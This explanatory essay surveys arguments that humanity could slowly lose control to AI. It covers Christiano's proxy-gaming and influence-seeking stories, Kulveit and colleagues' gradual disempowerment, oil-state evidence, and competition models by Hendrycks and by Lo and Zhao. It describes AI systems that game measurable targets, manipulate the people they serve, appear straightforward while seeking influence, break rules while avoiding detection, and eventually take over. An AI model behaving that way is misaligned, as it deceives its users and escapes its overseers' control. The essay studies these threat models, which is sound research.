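# Slow loss of control to AI: how the long-run future could go off course over centuries

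## How a slow loss of control differs from a sudden takeover

People could lose control to AI slowly, by passing decisions to AI systems one at a time, with good reasons each time, until after several generations they live in a world that few would have chosen and nobody can change. Most writing on AI catastrophe instead describes AI systems seizing power within days or years. Widely used definitions of loss of control cover both. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), describes general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but does not specify how quickly this happens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists gradual growth in the economic, cultural and governmental influence of AI systems as one route to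 that condition. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), enough disruption could even cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it.

An AI system is *aligned* if it is trying to do what the people it acts for want. This is close to the definition Paul Christiano, who formerly led an alignment team at OpenAI, gave in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. *Misalignment* is a gap between what people want and what an AI system, or a society run by such systems, pursues. The definition includes societies because a society can drift from what its members want even while each AI system in it does as its users ask. A *takeover* is a fast, deliberate seizure of power by AI systems against human resistance. In a *handover*, people pass a decision, a job or an office to AI systems, usually by choice.

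### A city and its budget

Take an invented city whose council buys an AI system to draft the annual budget. The drafts beat those of the finance office: fewer mistakes, cheaper borrowing, no favours for anyone's cousin. In the first year councillors read every line and change little. By the fifth they read a summary. The finance office shrinks, since it has less to do. Each year the supplier brings in a newer adviser and trains it partly on budgets that the old one wrote and the council approved. This is *succession*, in which one generation of AI systems trains, designs or chooses the next. (An AI generation, meaning one cycle of training and deployment, at present lasts about three months to a year.)

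The supplier also tunes each adviser on residents' satisfaction surveys. Suppose each one therefore puts 2% less than its predecessor into things the surveys miss, such as flood walls that no flood has tested yet, apprenticeships and the town archive. No councillor will fight a 2% cut, but after 35 years about half of that spending will be gone, and after a century about 87%.

By then the residents have changed too. They grew up without the archive and don't miss it. This is *value drift*, a change in the values of people, AI systems or institutions that nobody chose as a whole. A different questionnaire in the first year might have produced a different city. This is *path-dependence*, in which a later outcome depends on an earlier event that could have gone otherwise. If the council then writes the advisers into the city charter when no living person can draft a budget, that may be *lock-in*,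 an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

Each step was defensible when it was taken. But the calculation assumes that the errors all point the same way. If each adviser erred by 2% in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and after a century spending would typically be about 20% above or below its starting level. Even if the errors did all point the same way, a council that compared its spending with the original budget every ten years would find an 18% fall at the first check and could reverse it. Much of the disagreement about the slow scenario concerns such *course correction*, in which people or AI systems notice a departure from what people want and reverse it.

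### Christiano's two stories

The best-known early account is Christiano's short essay *What failure looks like* (2019). He tells two stories of what might happen if engineers failed to solve alignment, one about measurement and one about influence-seeking. He thought failure would more probably look like these than like the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. He wrote that none of the concerns were new.

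In the measurement story, trial and error works best for goals that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many methods of persuasion and keep the ones that work, but helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such quick test and requires understanding what would make the help good. Machine learning widens this gap because it lets people search through enormous numbers of strategies for any goal they can measure soon and easily. For example, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources.

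In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", companies, police forces and legislatures direct their AI systems using measurable proxies for what people want. The proxies work for a time, but then pursuing them stops producing what people wanted. Police reduce complaints by hiding their own failures. Investors hold shares in increasingly profitable firms while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have influenced the world. People notice and fix some of these problems, until the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and are also left to automated trial and error, with its own measurable targets. A country that sharply slows its use of AI falls behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong, partly because people really are getting richer for a while.

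In the influence-seeking story, the trouble starts in training, which tries out a vast number of ways of reasoning and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake will also score well, because a good score is a way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often such systems would appear, but he found it very plausible that they would by default. He also thought that because training changes systems gradually, it might reach one that does roughly the right thing before any is capable enough to benefit from scheming. Once influence-seeking systems exist, removing them is hard, because favouring systems that seem straightforward also favours systems that are good at seeming so. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack then sets off a cascade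 of failures. Christiano called this going out with a bang, although he also described a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order and nothing happens.

The measurement story, like the city's, has no plot and no villain. The influence-seeking story ends in a takeover, but a long and voluntary handover makes that takeover possible. Christiano saw no clear line between the two. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, describes the scenario he thought most likely to end in catastrophe. In it, AI systems run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code, do most trading and mostly monitor one another before anything bad happens. His optimistic futures also reach a point where AI systems acting together *could* take over, but only after people have good reason to think that the systems would not try. A world deep into a handover may therefore be heading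 for a takeover, a slow loss of control, or neither.

### Did Christiano mean a slow catastrophe?

Readers have disagreed about whether the measurement story was meant as a separate catastrophe that stays slow to the end. Dylan Matthews, in Vox, read it as a story of human irrelevance rather than extinction. Carl Shulman objected in a comment under the original essay that its phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into imagining that no robot army ever takes control. On his reading, AI systems pursuing badly chosen goals would end up controlling military force and use it to dispossess humanity.

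Christiano's replies conceded much of this. He agreed that the measurement story was misleading about time. It describes the last period in which people could still have changed the outcome, and that period might look very short to an onlooker. He thought the most misleading part was its closing image, in which humanity spreads through the stars with its present values reduced to one weak force among many. He wrote that a robot takeover would follow soon after things went wrong, perhaps within about a year. But he kept the story's mechanism, arguing that even developers who failed at alignment would probably manage to build systems that avoid killing people for quite some time, so the failure would first show up in facts too complicated for anyone to follow.

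Shulman also doubted that a state of partial misalignment could last. If people have fairly well aligned AI, they will use it to build better aligned AI and to undo earlier damage, such as social media feeds tuned for clicks. If they have lost the power to undo things, they will soon lose nearly everything else. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects centuries of mild misalignment, because it implies that people would either correct the misalignment or lose control much sooner.

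Two years later Christiano told Filan that his default picture was still of a world that gradually drifts off the rails. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and never finds out whom to hold to account. "Gradually" here describes how the loss feels to the people living through it, and the loss could still happen in a short time. Summaries of the essay have also been inconsistent on this point. In Sam Clarke's short version, the measurement story ends with humanity either extinct or mostly disempowered, a wording Clarke chose after a commenter complained that the first draft understated the disaster. The essay is good support for the claim that control can slip away with no visible break, but poor support for the claim that this would take centuries.

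In a different comment under the essay, Wei Dai, a frequent writer on these questions, imagined two scenarios closer to a long, slow failure. In the first, groups of people settle the universe with the help of their AI systems, and each group builds its own utopia, some of which are terrible. In the second, AI systems lock in a version of human values too early, for instance to protect those values from manipulation or drift. Christiano classed both as problems separate from alignment, since they could happen without the AI systems disobeying anyone. Both still count as misalignment of a whole society in the wider sense given above.

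### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The other common starting point comes from philosophy. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event ends humanity or ruins its prospects beyond recovery. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single superintelligent system whose effects reach everything quickly and in one direction, while an accumulative catastrophe has many sources, each acting on its own part of society, and the damage grows as their effects interact.

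Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has worn down trust, and automation has removed almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful publics and governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh answered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that none of them was as tightly connected as the present one, and pointed to the spread of COVID-19.

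Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe builds slowly until a trigger sets off a sudden collapse. A slow loss of control needs neither the trigger nor the collapse. The invented city, for example, never goes bankrupt, and its electricity stays on. But Kasirzadeh's main idea still applies: harms too small to alarm anyone can add up to an irreversible one.

Speed is also separate from intent. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sorts accounts of loss of control by pace, and separately by whether AI systems actively undermine human control or people passively stop exercising it. Most of the experimental work concerns the active kind. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged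 loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. They did not assess the passive route, so their grade is relevant to takeover but provides very little information about a slow handover.

### The scenarios side by side

| | Sudden takeover | Slow loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to a few years | Many AI generations, perhaps centuries |
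| Does any AI system intend harm? | Some systems mean to take power, whatever harm that does | None needs to; each may be doing what its operators asked |
| Visibility of each step | Preparations may stay hidden; the seizure itself is plain | Each step is public and often popular; the sum is hard to see |
| When recovery stops being possible | At the seizure, or shortly before it | At no clear date; people may learn of it only when they try to reverse course |
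| What is lost | Control, and probably many or all human lives | The quality and direction of the future; most people may live in comfort |
| Which remedies apply | Alignment research, tests for deception, central oversight of advanced AI, emergency plans | Monitoring across many sectors, human skills kept in use, regular review, limits on permanent commitments |

The row on recovery combines two obstacles that Christiano described to Filan. The first is that people who want to take work back from AI systems may find no one else who can do it about as efficiently. A country or company that opts out alone is then at a disadvantage, so reversal requires coordination. The second is that the AI systems could prevent the reversal if they did not want it, in a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of human ability. In a slow loss of control, the first obstacle can be enough to prevent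 recovery.

Kasirzadeh wanted both central control for decisive risks, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of monitoring bodies for accumulative risks. These bodies would watch separate sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track risk across the banking system. This kind of monitoring works best when the people doing it still know what outcomes they wanted, and value drift undermines that knowledge. Christiano observed that a society that has gone down a bad path is by construction content with where it has ended up, and there is nobody outside it to call for another try.

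### Where the views part

Several accounts explain how a slow loss of control might come about, and they can be true together. Jan Kulveit and co-authors describe *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps as institutions stop needing them, without any AI planning to seize power. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model lineages of AI systems that copy themselves, vary and compete. They find that selection can favour helping humans while AI depends on human support, but can stop doing so as AI grows more autonomous. In a third account, errors in values could build up even without competition, because each AI generation inherits its predecessor's small errors and adds some of its own. In a fourth, known as lock-in, a single early mistake would be enough if a person or an AI system made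 it permanent.

There are two other objections to the conclusion. One is that aligned AI systems would notice the drift and help people reverse it, as Shulman's comment suggests. The other is that AI values may come to shape the future, but this need not be a loss.

That last disagreement is about ethics, and no experiment will settle it. The others depend largely on three questions of fact. One is whether errors build up from one AI generation to the next or get corrected along the way. In the city, 87% of the spending was lost when errors built up, but very little was lost when they were corrected.

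Another question is whether people really are giving up influence, and whether they take it back when they dislike the result. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They therefore depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which he says is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. Kasirzadeh's diagram does allow for local recoveries, but the overall trend keeps getting worse.

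The remaining question is how long this would take, and whether choices made now could still matter by the end. A process lasting centuries would give people many chances to notice and turn back, but few choices made at its start could be expected to hold for that long.

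## The view that people lose influence once institutions stop needing them

Governments, companies and cultures have served people tolerably well, partly because they could not run without workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI will end this dependence, and that much of the good treatment will end with it. Their argument has six steps:

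1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want at present, although nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way by two means. *Explicit* control consists of deliberate acts such as voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. *Implicit* control comes from the fact that these systems run on human work and thought, so whatever harms people too badly also harms the system. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.
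3. When AI systems do the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI systems will pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Economic, cultural and political power convert into one another, so trouble in one system spreads.
6. If all three drift together, people end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the worst case unable to keep themselves alive.

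No step in the argument requires an AI system to disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" more broadly than Christiano did, to mean how well any system, including an economy, gives people what they want. The argument needs only that present institutions serve people better than institutions with no use for them would, so wars and human trafficking don't refute its first step.

### The economy

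In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century. Most people earn by working and spend what they earn, so firms have to make things people want in order to sell to them. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all gain by supplying it, and because the buyer has money from a useful job. People therefore have implicit control over the economy through their everyday work and spending. They also exert explicit control through strikes, boycotts, donations and refusing to work for a harmful industry.

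AI weakens people's influence as both workers and consumers. Striking or refusing to work in an industry achieves little if AI systems can do the work instead. As wages shrink, people spend less, so there is less reason to produce things for them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. Someone using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could both choose the sum and do it.

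Many economists would answer that some work will always be worth giving to people, because even a worker who is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, accepted this in principle in an interview published by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours in January 2026. But he thought employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth. As an example, he said that firms don't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour.

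Wages may also be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise while some tasks still need people, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages would therefore be consistent with both the pessimistic and optimistic views, which makes this part of the argument hard to test early.

The consequences could be mild or severe. In the mild case, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live well on dividends or state payments, but their share of the economy keeps shrinking until almost all activity serves AI operations. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and necessities become unaffordable even though the world is very rich, while entertainment might stay cheap.

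### Culture

People steer culture explicitly by teaching, criticising, moderating and deciding what to publish. They also control it implicitly, because songs, recipes, religions and ideologies have only ever spread through human beings. A belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. Many harmful ideas survived this process, but it limited the damage.

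Once AI systems can write, pass on and eventually consume an idea, it can spread without relying on healthy humans. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would adopt the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and AI companies now usually adjust their public models to keep the persona out, so the example also shows people noticing a problem and correcting it.

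The authors also worry about speed, because societies took decades to grow wary of spam, video game addiction and social media, and AI systems could produce and test new kinds of persuasion much faster. Meanwhile, human culture might look healthier than ever. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now make more elaborate art and share it more widely than before, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human culture as a whole could end up in a similar position.

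The claim about culture is the least settled part of the argument. The paper concedes that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, so it can be hard to tell whether a culture has drifted away from human interests or people have simply come to want other things. The same difficulty arises in the example of the city with the automated budget, where the residents never miss the archive.

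### The state

People control a state explicitly through elections and public consultations, and implicitly because the state depends on them. On implicit control, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their populations for taxes, labour and military service. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later. Even a totalitarian ruler needs guards, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

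AI could remove these dependencies one by one. If most income came from AI systems, governments would have less financial reason to care whether citizens are educated and productive. Automated surveillance and weapons would reduce the need for police and soldiers, who might refuse orders. AI systems that draft and interpret the law could make it so complicated that nobody can follow it without AI help. Elections might continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Crime might fall and services might improve, but a state able to predict and stop every protest could ignore its citizens with little risk.

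### Why the losses spread and why refusing is costly

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state might not restrain a bad economy, or a healthy culture a bad state, because the economy, the state and culture can influence each other for harm as readily as for good. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would leave them with more money for the next attempt.

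Fixing a problem in one part of society can also move it to another. If automation destroys wages, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. People could then afford food, but the government, which once relied on their taxes, would now support them and gain economic leverage over them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains the power to decide what they may read. Giving voters more direct power over the state makes it more vulnerable to whatever has gone wrong in the culture.

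Refusing to adopt AI is hard because adopting it works, at least at first. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a summary of the argument, describes how firms and politicians that adopt AI early succeed and their rivals copy them. Companies and countries that hold out alone then fall behind, as Christiano also expected. Duvenaud expects even a society fond of human beings to come to see a hospital that used human surgeons as reckless. People also stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, so fewer of them could take the work back, much as the city's finance office shrank.

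Jedlička thinks this makes technology sound too much like fate. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He also expects fear of advanced AI to provoke political conflict before the technology transforms society. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe, who argued that economic and military competition limits how societies turn out even when each actor can temporarily do something less competitive. Both positions leave a single country free to refuse, so the disagreement is mostly about how likely people are to refuse together.

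### What oil states show

If the argument is right, a government that doesn't need its citizens' money will listen to them less. Some governments, called *rentier states*, already live on rents, usually from oil, instead of taxing their populations. They can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich. Kulveit and colleagues use these states as an illustration and do not examine the large and disputed body of evidence on them.

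Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies of the "political resource curse", the claim that natural resource wealth tends to make government worse. He concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, increases corruption and helps trigger civil conflict in low- and middle-income countries. He found no consistent link between other minerals and less democracy. He did not think the pattern arose because bad government leads countries to pump more oil, since badly governed countries attract less exploration. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled 246 estimates from 29 studies and also found a negative association between oil and democracy. Its size varied a good deal between regions and with countries' institutions.

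The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Oil producers may differ from other countries in ways that have nothing to do with oil, so comparisons between countries can mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian rule. Some of their results even suggested a "resource blessing", in which greater reliance was associated with less authoritarian rule.

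Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil produced outside the West. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers. Between 1940 and 1980, countries producing at least $100 of oil a year per person became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries below that threshold democratised at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate when the threshold was set at $500. Lall, who used a statistical method to fill gaps in the data, also supported Andersen and Ross's conclusion.

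Their finding fits the mechanism well, because oil made a difference only once the state itself received the money. This suggests that the effect of AI depends largely on who collects the profits. If the state captures them, it could become a rentier state. If the AI companies keep them, as the oil companies once did, the state loses its old taxpayers without gaining a new income. That is a different problem, and oil states provide little evidence about it.

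A small experiment tests the link between taxes and accountability more directly. In a 2013 study of 1,863 villagers in Indonesia's Blora district, Paler found that taxation led people to monitor their officials more, while windfall revenue did not.

Oil's clearest effect is to keep existing autocracies in place. This is the main difficulty for the analogy, because the argument about AI also depends on working democracies decaying. The evidence on democracies is more reassuring. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that had none. Democracy suffered in the long run in most cases, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll studied Guyana, which recently found a great deal of oil, and saw only "politics with resources",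 not the transformation that the resource curse predicts. They also write, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, that there is still no consensus on oil's effect on democracy.

Exceptions like Norway are less reassuring because AI might reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil does. An oil state still needs teachers, soldiers, clerks and police. A government that could replace them all would have fewer reasons to hold back than any oil state has had. The evidence from oil states therefore cannot measure the danger from AI, and it might understate it.

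Citizens of oil states aren't always poor, either. Oil has made Saudis and Omanis far richer than they would otherwise be. *Position* (2026), a proposal for a "token tax" on AI use, describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela as living in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them, which is badly wrong about the first two countries. The Gulf states are a better parallel for relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say.

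### Could people live off shares and taxes?

If people own the AI companies, they could stop working, live on dividends and be richer than ever, and states could tax AI profits to support anyone without shares. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, argues that people could live off land and company ownership under a property system shared with AI systems. Even a small share of a vastly larger economy might be plenty.

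The tax half of this plan depends heavily on which tax a government picks. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which considers the United Kingdom, the lasting profit comes from owning AI technology, and much of that ownership is foreign. A robot tax would miss this profit because it falls on robotic work, where competition keeps margins low. Corporate tax would collect almost nothing, since local firms can deduct the licence fees they pay for AI. A tax on AI revenue or on payments leaving the country would reach the profit. Governments could instead promote competition between AI developers, which would lower prices for everyone but leave little profit to tax.

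So a government could collect the money, at least at first. Kulveit and his co-authors worry more about whether anyone would keep honouring people's claims over the generations, once people neither produce anything nor understand how the economy works. Duvenaud compared future shareholders to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, yet most of the new wealth went to others. This comparison is weaker than it sounds. By Duvenaud's own account, the aristocrats ended up only a little poorer in absolute terms, and they fell behind because they owned land when the growth was in factories. Someone with shares in the whole economy would benefit from growth wherever it happened. Duvenaud replied that ordinary investors often can't buy into the growth directly, and that most of the big AI companies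 were still privately held when he spoke. Stock market listings can let those investors buy in, although they would not help shareholders understand what they own.

His other reasons carry more weight over a long period:

- AI systems may not stay without legal rights forever if they become the most productive and persuasive members of society. Once they can own property, better investment returns could steadily increase their share.
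- A basic income depends on politics. If it is the only income most people have, the way to get ahead is to campaign for a bigger payment to one's own group, and a government under constant pressure of that kind has a motive to weaken its citizens.
- A guaranteed income for every new person also becomes unaffordable eventually unless somebody limits how many new people there are.
- Land gets more valuable as technology finds more uses for it. Governments already tax property in ways that push older people out of large houses. Duvenaud imagined a later society that regards an acre occupied by a few dozen people as "criminally decadent", because the same resources could support millions of virtual beings.

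Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing him, suggested that people would have made a deal long before then. AI systems with the resources of the solar system could leave humanity a large part of the Earth while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud asked who would be on the other side of the deal. He compared humanity to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single city government might decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one plot at a time, somebody next door will always want a bit more room. He concluded that the only stable good outcomes involve strong global coordination, but that frightened him too, because a bad global arrangement could also become permanent.

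Duvenaud thinks much depends on timing. People have considerable influence now but coordinate badly. AI should later make coordination easier by helping to negotiate and enforce agreements, but by then people may have little influence left to bargain with. If they secure a lasting settlement before that happens, share ownership could work for a very long time.

Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income. His case shows that ownership is fragile, but not that it will fail. It also leaves open who would gain. If courts and armies stopped protecting ordinary shareholders, the wealth might well go to a few powerful people, which would be a more familiar kind of disaster than losing control to AI. But the optimistic case also rests on a large assumption, that property will stay secure. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If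 Nothing Ever Happens*, complains that economists writing about the world after artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly all the work people do) tend to assume that its basic structure stays the same. Secure property is part of that structure, and judges, police and voters who own things themselves have always enforced it.

### What the authors would do about it

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, and the ones that governments could adopt soonest look the least durable.

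*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes measuring the problem first. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, the share of popular content created by people, and the complexity of new laws. Governments could do much of this now and continue for as long as someone wanted the results. But measurement alone wouldn't give people back any influence, and the paper notes that many of the social systems involved lack an outside reference point for judging whether they still serve people.

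The next set of measures limits AI through human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and progressive taxes on AI revenue. The authors expect these to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it, and countries that obey it may fall behind those that don't. *Position* urges governments to pass a token tax early, while they still have a reason to care about citizens. Passing it early helps, but every later government has to keep the tax, including those with less reason to.

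Efforts to strengthen human influence might last longer, because some of them work with the competition instead of against it. The authors suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, requiring AI systems and their outputs to be understandable to people, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. A delegate could keep up where its owner can't, if it stays loyal. Duvenaud called AI that is truly aligned to its users the biggest reason for hope, but he doubted that governments would let citizens keep AI systems willing to organise effectively against the government.

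The most lasting solution would be what the authors call "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole society of people and AI systems responsive to what people want. It is still a research topic, and they hope it can draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

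## The view that competition among AI systems wears alignment away

Kulveit and his co-authors expect people to lose influence even if every AI system does what its users ask. An older argument holds that competition would change the AI systems themselves, even if none of them disliked people and nobody wanted that outcome. Suppose two AI systems start out equally common and have the same income. One spends 5% of its income on something that benefits people but earns nothing, such as keeping a town's water clean, while the other spends everything on running more copies of itself. After ten AI generations, the helpful system will be only about 60% as common as its rival.

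In the invented city, the 2% cuts added up only because every adviser erred in the same direction. Competition among AI systems could push their errors in the same direction, because traits that slow a system's spread tend to become rarer.

### From artificial life to AI companies

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would create organisms able to reproduce and evolve. At first, engineers would alter the designs for commercial purposes, and people and machines would both benefit. Later the machines might control their own designs and become "self-modifying, autonomous tools". They would then evolve much faster than biological organisms, because they could pass improvements directly to their successors instead of waiting for lucky mutations. Economic and political pressure would keep making the machines more capable, and eventually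 they might compete with people. Farmer and Belin didn't think this had to end badly, and hoped for successors wiser than humanity. But they wanted people to act early, while people still set the machines' basic drives.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how competition could remove what makes life worthwhile even as society grew richer and more complex. In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and then outsource mental work they used to do themselves, from arithmetic to decisions about their own lives. Anyone who keeps doing this work personally loses out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a technologically advanced society with no conscious members. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious, but constant drudgery leaves no room for humour, love, games or art.

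Those who still valued such things might run out of resources and die out. They might also keep their numbers while their share of the world's wealth shrank towards nothing, much like the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bostrom counted both as disasters, because resources that could have supported worthwhile lives would go to waste. He wrote that there was no strong reason to think that evolution would take this course by default, or to think that it wouldn't.

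Two centuries of rising living standards don't settle whether competition among AI systems would wear alignment away. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population, and Bostrom pointed out that people reproduce slowly and often choose to have fewer children than they could support. A population of digital minds might double in days. Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, discusses a similar worry that AI systems replicating very quickly could compete so hard that human values disappear, and traces it to Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

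*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the argument to the AI industry. It uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI development seems to meet all three, because companies adapt models to different uses, build new ones from the data and designs of old ones, and copy what succeeds.

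Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whatever the system intends. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has every option the first has, plus a few profitable illegal ones, so it will tend to do better. How long this takes depends on how quickly AI generations follow one another, and Hendrycks thinks millions or billions could pass in one human lifetime.

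But Lewontin's conditions don't show that selfish systems win. Hendrycks cites web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology, and Chrome displaced Internet Explorer largely by giving users more of what they wanted. Whether helpful or selfish systems spread depends on what people reward and how much the systems still rely on people.

### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, published a model in November 2026 in which either kind of system can win. They began with the writer Samuel Butler's 1863 conjecture that machines would treat people kindly because machines depend on people. In the model, dependence alone isn't enough, because when helpful AI systems make people more numerous or more capable, every AI system can benefit, including those that gave no help. Helpfulness survives competition only if the helpful systems gain something that their rivals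 don't.

The individual in the model is an *AI instance*, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that inherit the same behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a *lineage*. In each AI generation, an instance either provides a service to people, which slows its own growth, or uses all its resources to make more instances. Lo and Zhao call these actions "aligned" and "self-directed". These labels describe only what an instance does, whereas Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do.

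Occasionally a shock hits a whole AI lineage at once. Its instances share software, hardware and data centres, so a single flaw or power failure can stop them all. They then resume running only if people restore them or the lineage can restore itself. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping people improves an instance's chance of surviving such a shock.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
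|---|---|---|
| Aligned share, *f* | Fraction of a lineage's instances that help people in a given AI generation | The model's result |
| Shock probability, *p* | Chance of a shock in a given AI generation | 0.05 |
| Cost of alignment, *c* | Fraction of normal growth that an instance gives up by helping | 0.10 |
| Targeting accuracy, *s* | Chance that people restore an instance that helped; for one that didn't, the chance is 1 − *s* | 1 (perfect) |
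| Human restoration capacity, *H* | Instances added to the next AI generation for each one that people restore | Only the ratio *A*/*H* matters |
| Autonomous restoration capacity, *A* | Instances that the lineage carries forward without human help, for each one the shock hit | From 0 upwards |

With these numbers, a shock arrives once every twenty AI generations on average. Suppose exactly one arrives in twenty generations, and the lineage can't restore itself. In each normal generation, whatever part of the lineage helps people loses 10% of its growth, and only that part survives the shock.

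| Share that helps people | Growth kept over 19 normal generations | Part that survives the shock | Relative size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lineage that never helps people grows fastest until the shock destroys it. The one that always helps is safe but slow, and the lineage that splits its instances evenly ends up largest. For cases in which people offer nothing except restoration after a shock, Lo and Zhao derive the aligned share that selection favours in the long run:

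*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)(*A*/*H*)/(2*s* − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. When *s* is ½, people can't tell the two kinds of instance apart, and the share is 0.

The term *p*/*c*, the *hedge*, is the value of helping people as insurance. It rises when shocks are more frequent and falls when helping takes more resources. The next term, *leakage*, accounts for self-directed instances that people restore by mistake, which get the insurance without having helped. The last term, *substitution*, reflects that a lineage that can restore itself has less need to earn human help.

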